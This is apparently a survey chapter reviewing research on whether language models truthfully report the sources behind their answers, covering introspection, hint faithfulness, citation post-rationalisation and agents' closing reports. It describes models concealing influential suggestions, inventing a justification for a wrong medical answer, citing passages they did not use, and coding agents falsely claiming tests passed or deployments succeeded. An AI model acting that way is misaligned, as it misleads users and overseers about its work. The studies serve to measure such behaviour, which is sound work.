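Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that you know whether you are hungry without having to observe your own behaviour. The dispute about language models is whether a model has similar access to which sources it used, or can only infer this as an outside observer could.

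Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) make an influential argument for privileged access in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the response. They also trained a different model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour and compared how accurately the two predicted it. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. When further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions fitted the new behaviour better than the old.

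Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out internally what they would say and then reporting the property they were asked about. In principle, a model could report its sources this way, by simulating the answer it would have given without a particular item. But the models' advantage in predicting themselves disappeared on the task closest to reporting sources. When asked whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

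*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation for why a model might predict its own behavior better than another model can. The two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, and that difference could produce the result without any introspection. The study compared models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

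Researchers also disagree about what should count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) is stricter and requires a model to do better than another model that sees the same prompt and output. Models did not meet this condition, because they judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. When asked to write a "crazy" sentence, they generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting.

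The stricter condition is the right one for source reports because a report that only repeats what another model could infer from the transcript may be correct, but it gives the user no evidence they couldn't get elsewhere.

The two studies most directly about influence disagree. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to explain several aspects of a target model's processing, including which parts of the input changed its output when removed. The target model explained itself better than other models did, including more capable ones. Models more similar to the target also gave better explanations of its internal features. These results are compatible with a model having privileged access to its own processing, but they also suggest that some of the advantage comes from similarity.

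Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained models to predict whether a specific edit to the prompt would change something the model had done in a real conversation. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned from examples of their own behaviour and from examples of the other's, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. In the wider study, Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript, predicted the effects of edits about as well as the models trained to predict their own behaviour. These edits were more varied than the planted hints of earlier studies, so they are a better guide to ordinary use, but both models in the direct comparison were small.

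The source-trace experiments show that a report depends on the model's internal state, which is necessary for privileged access but not sufficient. An observer who read the instructions, the document and the question could have predicted every report in the table above. The model may have made the same inference while it read the question, and stored the result.

### A result that would show privileged access

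A convincing test needs cases where the text does not reveal the source. For example, researchers could collect many conversations in which a user offers an equally plausible suggestion and the model adopts it, then use removal tests to find which suggestions influenced the model. The model would have privileged access if it could tell the influential suggestions from the others better than an outside model that had read the same conversations and learned from the same number of removal-test results. This advantage would have to hold when the two models swapped roles. It should also hold against a closely similar outside model, to address the objection that the advantage only reflects differences between the models.

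Another useful test would be to change which source the model uses without changing the text, then check whether its report changes too. Afendulev and colleagues came close to this when they steered models during the answer, but they didn't ask those models for a source. Their steering directions would also be unsuitable for this test because they alter reports directly. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives a reason for such interventions. A model can report an internal signal accurately by relying on something that merely tends to accompany it, and only an intervention that separates the two will reveal this.

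No published study meets all of these conditions. Until one does, it is safer to treat a model's report of its sources as an inference that another model could also make. Nisbett and Wilson reached much the same view of people's reports. On this view, a model would tend to make similar errors to people, crediting a relevant document that did not affect the answer and leaving out an influence that seems a poor reason for it, such as a user's guess.

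## Whether models name the information their answers depended on

When a user's guess determines a frontier model's answer, the model usually doesn't report the guess. Zhou and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without training any of them to report their sources. They used the four-answer removal rule and the "RELIED ON:" line described earlier.

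### Eleven models and a user's guess

The test used 1,708 questions. About half were general knowledge, and the rest came from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model answered every question twice, once with a correct suggestion from the user and once with a wrong one. The suggestions were tentative, worded as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure."

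Most suggestions made no difference. Wrong suggestions swayed the models on 0.6–5.9% of the general-knowledge questions and 3.1–11.8% of the misconception questions. These and the correct suggestions that fixed a wrong answer added up to 126 to 396 influential suggestions per model.

| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when not influential | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions |
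|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 | 270 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 | 396 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 5% | 0.57 | 266 |
| GPT-5 nano | 20% | 9% | 0.56 | 298 |
| GPT-5 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 | 237 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 | 207 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% | 0.54 | 191 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 | 126 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 | 282 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 | 225 |
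| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 | 184 |

Nine of the eleven models credited a suggestion that had influenced their answer in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 credited such suggestions much more often, but they also credited many that had made no difference. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-6.1-sol, for example, scored the same as GPT-5.

At least 98.9% of responses contained a usable closing line, so models ignoring the format doesn't explain the low scores. When an answer agreed with the suggestion but its closing line named nothing, the researchers searched the rest of the response for a disclosure of the influence. They found one in at most 3% of the influential cases. About 13% of these responses mentioned the suggestion, as in "Norway (which you mentioned)", without saying that the answer depended on it.

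Another possible explanation is that the models misinterpreted the instruction, which ambiguously asked for any information the answer "depends on". The researchers therefore gave three small open models a stricter instruction to name only information without which they would have answered differently. This changed how often the models credited suggestions but hardly improved their accuracy. With the stricter wording, for example, Qwen3-14B credited 78–97% of the influential suggestions and 44–46% of the others. Nobody has tried this wording on the eleven frontier models.

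### What a reader can learn from the line

Gemini 3.8 Flash almost never credits a suggestion and GPT-5 mini usually does, but a reader learns almost nothing from either, because each model credits suggestions at nearly the same rate whether or not they influenced the answer. Suppose that one suggestion in ten is influential, which is near the upper end of what the test found. The chance that a given suggestion was influential is then 10% before the reader sees the closing line. It rises to 10.8% if GPT-5 mini credits the suggestion and falls to 8.4% if it writes "none". If Gemini 3.8 Flash writes "none", the chance falls only to 9.9%.

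Balanced accuracy does not show one difference between the other models. A credit from GPT-5.5 raises the chance that the suggestion made a difference from 10% to 21%, while one from Claude Opus 5.5 raises it to about 36%, because Opus so rarely credits a suggestion that made no difference. But Opus would give credit in only about 3% of its answers, and its "none" would lower the chance only to 9.3%. A removal test is therefore worth running when a model like this gives credit, but its usual "none" doesn't justify skipping the test.

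### Agreement and dependence

A reader could ignore the closing line and assume that the suggestion was influential whenever the answer matches it. This matching rule never misses an influential suggestion, because the removal rule only counts a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer. But it wrongly credits correct suggestions that the model didn't need. If a model knew most of the answers, it would agree with nearly all the correct suggestions and reject nearly all the wrong ones. The matching rule would then falsely credit about half of the non-influential suggestions, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.75, which is higher than any of the eleven models scored. Zhou and colleagues measured the rule on the answers of open models they had trained, where it scored 0.76–0.89.

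The matching rule works best when the suggestion is wrong. A model that knows the right answer seldom adopts a wrong one unless someone suggests it, so agreement with a wrong suggestion is strong evidence of influence. But a reader who could tell that the suggestion was wrong would not need the rule. When the suggestion is correct, the model may already have known the answer, and the rule scored only 0.53–0.58 on the two Qwen models in these cases.

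The rule credits every answer that agrees with the suggestion, so it scores exactly 0.50 on those answers. A report would be most useful for these answers, because the user can't tell from the match alone whether they have a second opinion. The frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on them, with GPT-5.5 again the highest.

Even when GPT-5 mini gave a different answer from the one the user had suggested, it credited the suggestion in 65–70% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 22–39%. Some of these suggestions may have prompted the model to correct the user, which the removal rule doesn't count as influence, but it's unlikely that so many did. A simpler explanation is that these models often list whatever information they were given.

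### Different items, different errors

The same model can fail to credit one kind of information that influenced its answer and credit another kind that didn't. Zhou and colleagues tested small open models on 105 questions, presenting the same claimed answers in several forms. Qwen3-8B never credited a user's suggestion that influenced its answer. When the same claimed answer appeared as the top web search result, the model credited the search in 94% of cases where it influenced the answer and 49% of cases where it didn't. When the user claimed to be a professor in the field, the figures were 89% and 52%.

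Gemini 3.1 Pro was similarly inconsistent with notes in the system prompt. One note gave an answer key "for grading only", and the model credited it in 92% of the cases where it influenced the answer and in none of the others. Another note stated the answer as context, and the model credited it nearly every time, including in 96% of the cases where it made no difference. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini never credited the answer key when it influenced their answers, but there were only 8 such cases for GPT-5 and 14 for GPT-5 mini.

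The results for Qwen3-8B fit the view that models credit whatever seems a plausible reason for an answer, but plausibility can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the two system-prompt notes so differently. A developer who has checked a model's reports about one kind of item can't assume that its reports about another kind are equally reliable.

### Hints in the reasoning and in the answer

In an older line of experiments, researchers add a hint that points to a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, select the cases where the model switches to that option, and check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

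These experiments measure only omissions. A model that mentioned every hint, including the ones it ignored, would get a perfect score.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA Diamond. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation, and an answer key obtained without authorisation. The models changed their answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases. According to Claude Sonnet 4, which was used as the judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not acknowledge hints noticeably more often.

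DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's experiment, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader standard, and the model may have changed between the studies. A percentage from a hint experiment therefore depends heavily on how the researcher words the hint and judges the result.

The reasoning is also the wrong place to look if the user sees only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". Across 10,506 cases, the words appeared:

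- in both the reasoning and the answer in 32%;
- only in the reasoning in 55%;
- only in the answer in 0.5%;
- in neither in 12%.

The table gives the results by model. The first two columns of figures show how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, according to two classifiers. The last column shows how often the hint words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

| Model | In the reasoning (Sonnet judge) | In the reasoning (phrase search, then judges) | Only in the reasoning (keywords) |
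|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% | 93% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% | 88% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% | 24% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% | 20% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% | 37% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% | 32% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% | 59% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% | 44% |
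| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% | 33% |

The four models that the Sonnet judge rated most open in their reasoning were among the least open in their answers. GPT-OSS-120B used no hint words in any of its 819 answers.

Much of this gap has a less troubling explanation. Young read more than 60 cases and found that the most common pattern among the least open models was an answer consisting of a single letter, which leaves out all explanation, including any mention of the hint. The keyword search may also exaggerate how often the reasoning acknowledges a hint, because words such as "source" and "evaluation" can easily appear for other reasons in reasoning that runs to thousands of words.

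Other answers were misleading. In one question about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 followed a hint to the wrong option, even though its reasoning had noted that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported the right one. Its visible answer justified the wrong option with a physiological argument about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in its reasoning. A reader would have taken this for an independent medical judgment.

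Young suggests that the gap arises because training rewards only the final answer, so nothing encourages a model to repeat an acknowledgment from its reasoning in its answer. He didn't test this hypothesis. The closing line in Zhou and colleagues' test gives better evidence about answers than a keyword search does, because every model is asked for its sources. If a model omits an influence there, a terse format can't explain the omission.

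### The same transcripts, different percentages

Estimates of how often models' reasoning acknowledges a hint can vary widely with the classifier used. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), also by Young, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases found acknowledgments in 74%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the remaining cases raised this to 83%. The separate Sonnet judge found acknowledgments in 70%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the panel method and the Sonnet judge differed by 31 percentage points, enough to move it from first place to seventh among the models.

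The disagreement was even larger for the professor hints. Models acknowledged 97% of them according to the phrase search and panel, the highest rate for any kind of hint, but 54% according to the Sonnet judge, the second lowest.

Much of this is because the phrase search counts any mention of the hint, such as "the professor says B", while the Sonnet judge checks whether the reasoning depends on the hint to reach its answer. The stricter standard is better for a report about sources, since a model can mention a professor's opinion while presenting its answer as its own work.

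Asking for a separate statement makes classification much easier. Zhou and colleagues used a judge to read the closing lines, and two annotators agreed with it on 98% and 94% of a sample.

### Is an unmentioned hint a false report?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an unmentioned hint does not prove that the reasoning misrepresents how the model reached its answer. In their view, a model's computation involves many influences at once and an account in ordinary language can't include them all, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false.

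Researchers gave three small models hints from a professor, hints in metadata, and black squares that marked the suggested option. At least 80% of the reasoning that followed a hint did not mention it. But when the researchers replaced this reasoning with three dots, the answer often changed, in as many as 60% of cases for one model and hint, so the reasoning had evidently contributed to the answer. They also found that reasoning that never mentioned the hint could still carry part of its effect.

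Their other main argument uses repeated sampling. If a model leaves out the hint only because it has to be selective, some of its responses should mention it. Let n be the number of sampled responses that adopt the hinted answer, and c the number of those that mention the hint. The chance that k of them include at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With professor hints, Google's gemma-3-4b-it reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With metadata and black squares, more samples made hardly any difference.

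According to Young, a 2025 post by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued that a model's reasoning can be informative even when it isn't faithful. Young's own figures support this, since hint words appeared in the reasoning in 88% of the cases where a hint had changed the answer. It's better for developers to read the reasoning when they can than to rely on the final answer alone. In Zhou and colleagues' test, this wasn't possible for the frontier models because their reasoning was hidden.

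The objection is a good one about reasoning, because the models weren't asked to list their influences there. It is much weaker for a report that is supposed to list sources. If the report ends with "none" when the user's suggestion influenced the answer, that line is false, even if the reasoning was allowed to leave the suggestion out.

Repeated sampling doesn't make the report reliable either, because the user normally gets only one response. A model that mentioned the hint in one response out of eight would have an 88% chance of mentioning it at least once in sixteen responses. Some reports also name a source that made no difference, and that error can't be excused on the grounds that reports are incomplete.

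The objection becomes stronger as the number of items grows. An agent that has read 50 files can't usefully describe everything that affected its work, and a short summary isn't meant to. Developers who want a complete list have to ask for one and say how much an item must matter to be included.

### From short questions to agents' closing reports

Most items in an agent's context are tool outputs and documents, which small open models tended to over-credit. All three main models that Zhou and colleagues tested credited tool outputs in at least a third of the cases where those outputs had made no difference. False attribution may therefore be a bigger problem for agents than the results with user suggestions imply. This is an extrapolation, because the test used single search results with short answers. When the researchers put two conflicting items in one prompt, the same models had a balanced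 accuracy of 0.61–0.67.

Researchers studying real agent runs have mostly compared agents' final reports with execution logs, which record every command the agent gave. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%).

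Yang and colleagues studied the kinds of error in 339 other claims that users had challenged and agents had then retracted or corrected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. In another 8%, the agent had attached real evidence to the wrong thing. For example, one agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had run on the old version. The agent had named the wrong source for a piece of information in only three claims.

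That low number is weak evidence of how often agents misreport their sources. A user had to notice and dispute each of the 339 claims. A developer soon discovers that a fix doesn't work, but has no comparable way to discover that the agent relied on an outdated note without mentioning it. The study also looked for wrong claims, so it would miss cases where the agent left out a source.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured what reports leave out, using 5,115 sessions from the same collection. On average, a closing report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. A language model that saw only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, counting only the types of action.

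The 9.4% figure mainly shows that reports are short. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of the actions, even if one claim described many of them, such as "I updated all twelve configuration files". The 2026 study *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* takes a more useful approach by comparing how well questions about the state of the task can be answered from the report and from the execution record.

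Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared agents' reports with the plans the agents had stated beforehand. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). This fits with agents partly reconstructing their work from what they had meant to do. But some of the pattern follows from how the researchers defined their measures. If every planned step appears in the log in the right order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so the report can't resemble the plan more closely than the log. Reports did tend to resemble the plan more closely once agents had departed far from it, and this is stronger evidence because the definitions don't guarantee it.

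Automated checks of reports against logs work better for some claims than for others, and their accuracy also depends on the method. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim. It accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a human coder accepted 36%, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. In one rejected claim, an agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had run none. Yang and colleagues had more success with a detector that used GPT-6 Astra, guided by their list of common errors. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60% when given only a general request to look for unfaithful claims.

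A log can also expose some false claims about sources, because a file can't have influenced an agent's work if its contents never reached the agent's context. But the log can't show whether a file the agent opened made any difference. Neither log study re-ran an agent with an item removed, so neither can show how often agents correctly name the information their work depended on.

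## Whether cited passages were the ones used

An inline citation can point to a passage that supports the answer but that the model didn't use. Suppose a user gives a model two documents and asks for the capital of Germany. One document says that the capital is Berlin, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first. This citation is correct, but the model may have remembered the capital from its training and then cited the document that matched. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* and call the behaviour post-rationalisation. They count a citation as faithful only if the passage supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

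Post-rationalisation matters most when documents change. If a company updates its price list but its agent keeps quoting the old price from memory, a citation to the updated list makes that price look current.

### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues devised a probe for post-rationalisation that has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from several retrieved passages and cites them.
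2. The researcher copies a few words of a cited statement into a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers again, and the researcher checks whether it now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

Adding a few stray words to another passage gives the model no new evidence, and the passage it cited before is still available. If the model now cites the altered passage, it probably chose the citation by matching words rather than by tracking where the statement came from.

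In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The passages it was given also included a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to that summary, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, even though the article was still among the passages.

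Wallat and colleagues ran the original probe on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built to answer from documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries. After planting, the model cited 12% of random documents, 57% of those it had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% of those it had cited for something else.

Some features of the test may have raised these figures. The model could cite several documents for one statement, so it could add the altered document alongside the one it had originally cited. Cohere's prompt also told the model to write its answer first without citations and then with them, which may encourage it to look for sources afterwards. The percentages cover only the 63–70% of cases in which the old statement reappeared in the new answer.

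### Running the probe without planted words

A model might cite the altered passage even if nobody had planted anything in it. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control, a run with the same passages but without the planted words. The effect of planting is

effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

They also required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop its original citation to cite the altered passage. The ranges in the table cover four sets of questions.

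| Where the researchers planted the words | Command R+, planted | Qwen, planted | Qwen, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage from an unrelated source | 12% | 2–11% | 0–1% |
| A relevant passage that the model had not cited | 57% | 3–15% | 0% |
| A passage cited for another claim, counting citations for the tested claim | 55% | 11–20% | 0–0.2% |
| The same passage, counting citations anywhere in the answer | – | 79–90% | 100% |

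For relevant uncited passages, the design determines the control rate. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the researchers had set the model to always give the same answer to the same prompt. The original answer did not cite the passage for the claim.

In the last row, the model cites the altered passage in 79–90% of answers, but planting made a citation less likely. The researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited elsewhere in its answer, so the control rate is 100%. Without that control, the rate would misleadingly suggest that the model post-rationalises constantly.

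This undermines the original 55% if that figure counts citations anywhere in the answer. Wallat and colleagues say they looked for citations attached to the copied statement, which would avoid most of the problem. But they reported no control, so the 55% is the least reliable of their three figures.

Models that companies offer online often vary between identical runs, so anyone who runs the probe on one has to measure the control rate rather than assume it is zero. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had GPT-5.4 repeat answers from identical search records, and its decision whether to cite a particular document changed in 15% of cases.

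When the words were planted in relevant uncited passages, they drew the citation for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three sets use Wikipedia, and their combined rate is about one claim in eight. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, but Khan and Bhuyan can't say which difference explains its lower rate. The rate on one set of questions therefore doesn't describe a model in general.

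Some of these citations may have been reasonable, because passages retrieved for the same question often overlap. For 37% of the Natural Questions items, all five passages came from a single document. A passage that the model had not cited might therefore have supported the claim anyway. Passages taken from a different question are very unlikely to support it, and with those the effect was smaller but still present, at 10.8%, 4.4%, 7.6% and 2.1% on the four sets.

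### Search agents trained to answer correctly

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high score. The score usually depends on whether the final answer matches a reference answer. One might hope that this training also teaches agents to cite the passages where they found their answers.

Khan and Bhuyan tested this with three agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. They gave every model the same five passages and prompt. The table shows how often each model moved its citation to the planted words in a relevant uncited passage.

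| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent cited more faithfully than the base model by a statistically significant margin. R-Search did worse than the base model on all four sets, and the difference was significant on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 points worse.

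According to the researchers, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 7 points. A fall that large would have halved the base model's rate on Natural Questions or HAGRID, and it was impossible on RAGTruth, where the base rate was only 2.9%. The confidence intervals are more informative. They are consistent with Search-R1 having cut the rate by up to 6.9 points on Natural Questions and 4.9 on HAGRID. On RAGTruth, which supplied the most claims, they allow a fall of at most 0.7 points for any agent. The study therefore makes a large improvement unlikely but doesn't exclude a moderate one on the Wikipedia questions.

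The agents had also learned to run their own searches over several steps, but here they could not search at all. An agent that chooses its own searches might cite differently. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the two were not judged on the same claims.

One reason to expect no improvement is that the reward ignores citations, so an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage gets full marks. R-Search's training also rewarded steps in the search, but not citations. *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about evidence in general. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the agent read it in a search result or remembered it, so training can't teach the agent to prefer the search result. In the paper's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol judged that in 16.0% of cases Search-R1's reasoning did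 not rest on the retrieved text. The judge read transcripts and did not re-run the agent, so this figure measures whether the retrieved text supported the reasoning, not whether it influenced the agent.

### What a moved citation shows

In the Ledger case, four words were enough to change which source the model cited, but this doesn't show that the model had ignored the article it cited first. The probe would have given the same result whether the model had read Ledger's name in that article or remembered it from training. Even in the second run, the model may have taken its answer from the article while citing the cartoon.

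A citation that stays in place doesn't prove that the model used the passage either, because a model that answered from memory could still choose the passage that fits best and keep that choice after the planting. So the 14.0% on Natural Questions is not an estimate of how many cited passages the model hadn't used, and the true share could be higher or lower.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation. They had told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage now contained words from the answer, so citing it could count as following instructions. This explanation is weak in the Ledger case, because "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't state the claim, but it is stronger when the four words happen to contain the relevant fact. The researchers chose the words by counting letters and did not check the flagged cases by hand.

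The probe does show that a citation can depend on wording unrelated to where the answer came from. Similarly, van Dort and Heuss found that whether one small model cited a source depended largely on matching names. Layout can matter too. Selvam and Ghosh rewrote web pages with the same facts, either as continuous prose or with headings and lists. The structured version received about half a citation more per answer, while a competing page with the same information received about as many in either case. But the layout may also have changed which page the model used, so this result is harder to interpret than the one from the planted words.

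### Removing or changing the cited information

A removal test would show whether the Ledger article influenced the answer, but Khan and Bhuyan did not run one. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes such a test on another question. A model correctly said that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited exactly the two articles the benchmark lists as evidence. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. Removing one of the cited articles had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations. This is a single example, and some of those seven removals may have changed only the citations.

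In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) tested an agent that explores a network of people, films and other entities, each linked to text. The agent typically visited 12 entities and cited two. On 25 questions that the model couldn't answer from memory, the agent got 19 right. It got 9 right after the researchers removed everything it had cited, and 21 right when they instead removed the same number of uncited items at random. This suggests that the drop wasn't just due to having less information, and that the citations, as a group, pointed to evidence that mattered.

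Terrenzi and colleagues also conclude that the agent depended on entities it had visited but not cited. Removing those entities lowered its score from 19 to 17. This is weak evidence for this agent, since removing entities at random raised the score by two questions.

Removing a passage may not change the answer, even if the model read it, because the model may already know the answer or find it in another passage. Changing the information in the passage avoids this problem. If the Ledger article is edited to name a different actor and the model repeats the false name, it must have taken the name from the article.

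In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether six open models with up to 14 billion parameters had used the passages they cited. The researchers chose answers containing a number, typically a year, that also appeared in the passages. They replaced that number with a false one in all the passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, while one that repeated the original number had relied on memory.

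Between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory, depending on the model. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose with model size, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. The rate also depended on how far the date was moved. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% for shifts of 2 to 5 years and 16.3% for shifts of 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the 4.6% figure is a better guide to ordinary documents.

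The models cited passages for answers from memory about as often as for answers taken from the passages. Qwen2.5-7B attached a citation to all 35 claims it made from memory and to 96% of those it took from the passages. In one answer it correctly dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977 and cited three passages, although they now gave the year as 1952. In the price list example, the model would likewise repeat the old price and cite the updated list for it.

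About a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's answers included both the false value from the source and the value the model had learned in training, with a note that the source seemed to be wrong. Readers can learn much more about where an answer came from this way than from a citation.

Automatic checkers that judge whether a passage supports a claim could not identify which claims the model had made from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and cites a passage that agrees with its answer. Even a perfect checker would approve such a citation, so this would explain the failure in ordinary use. It doesn't explain the failure in this test, because none of the 35 claims matched the number in the cited passage and a good checker should have rejected them all.

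The results also show that a citation's accuracy depends on what "used" means. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original number for 220 of 425 claims, so a removal test would find that the passages made no difference to about half of the claims. But for 191 of those 220, the model switched to the false number when the passages changed, which shows that it had been taking the number from the passages even though it didn't need them. Citing such a passage is accurate if the citation means that the model got the number there, but not if it means that the model needed the passage to give that number.

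Abbas and colleagues changed every passage at once, so their test can't show whether the model used the particular passage it cited. Researchers could find out by giving each passage a different false number. If passage 1 gave the year as 1971 and passage 4 gave it as 1985, they could tell from the answer which passage the model had used and check whether it cited that one. Conflicting passages might make the model behave unusually. However, the test requires no access to the model's internals, so researchers could also run it on frontier models.

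## Whether agents can tell which lessons and passages helped

Even if an agent always cited the passage it had used, a developer wouldn't know whether the passage had improved the answer. In the invoice example, the outdated retry note influenced the code and made it worse. A memory system needs a way to identify lessons that do harm, and many systems use a language model to judge them.

### How memory systems collect ratings

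*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ACE, a playbook system with three roles. A Generator attempts the task and points out which lessons were useful or misleading. A Reflector draws new lessons from the record of the attempt, and a Curator adds them to the playbook. Each lesson has counters for how often the system has marked it helpful or harmful. In the main experiments, a single model, DeepSeek-V3.1, played all three roles, so it was rating lessons it had written itself.

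In the version of ACE that Pham and colleagues ran, the Reflector reads each attempt along with the whole playbook and some feedback, then tags the lessons relevant to the attempt as helpful, harmful or neutral. Depending on the benchmark, the feedback may be a pass or fail, the result of each test, or a score. One lesson, about reading identifiers from earlier tool outputs, received 166 helpful tags and no harmful ones. The agent never sees the tags, and this version never deletes a lesson because of them, so they only record the Reflector's judgments.

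Dynamic Cheatsheet, another memory system, rewrites its whole playbook after each batch of tasks. The model that rewrites it also judges which attempts succeeded, without seeing the reward, and counts each lesson's successful uses. If it misjudges an attempt, the counts are wrong. ExpeL has the model vote its stored insights up or down and drops an insight when its score reaches zero.

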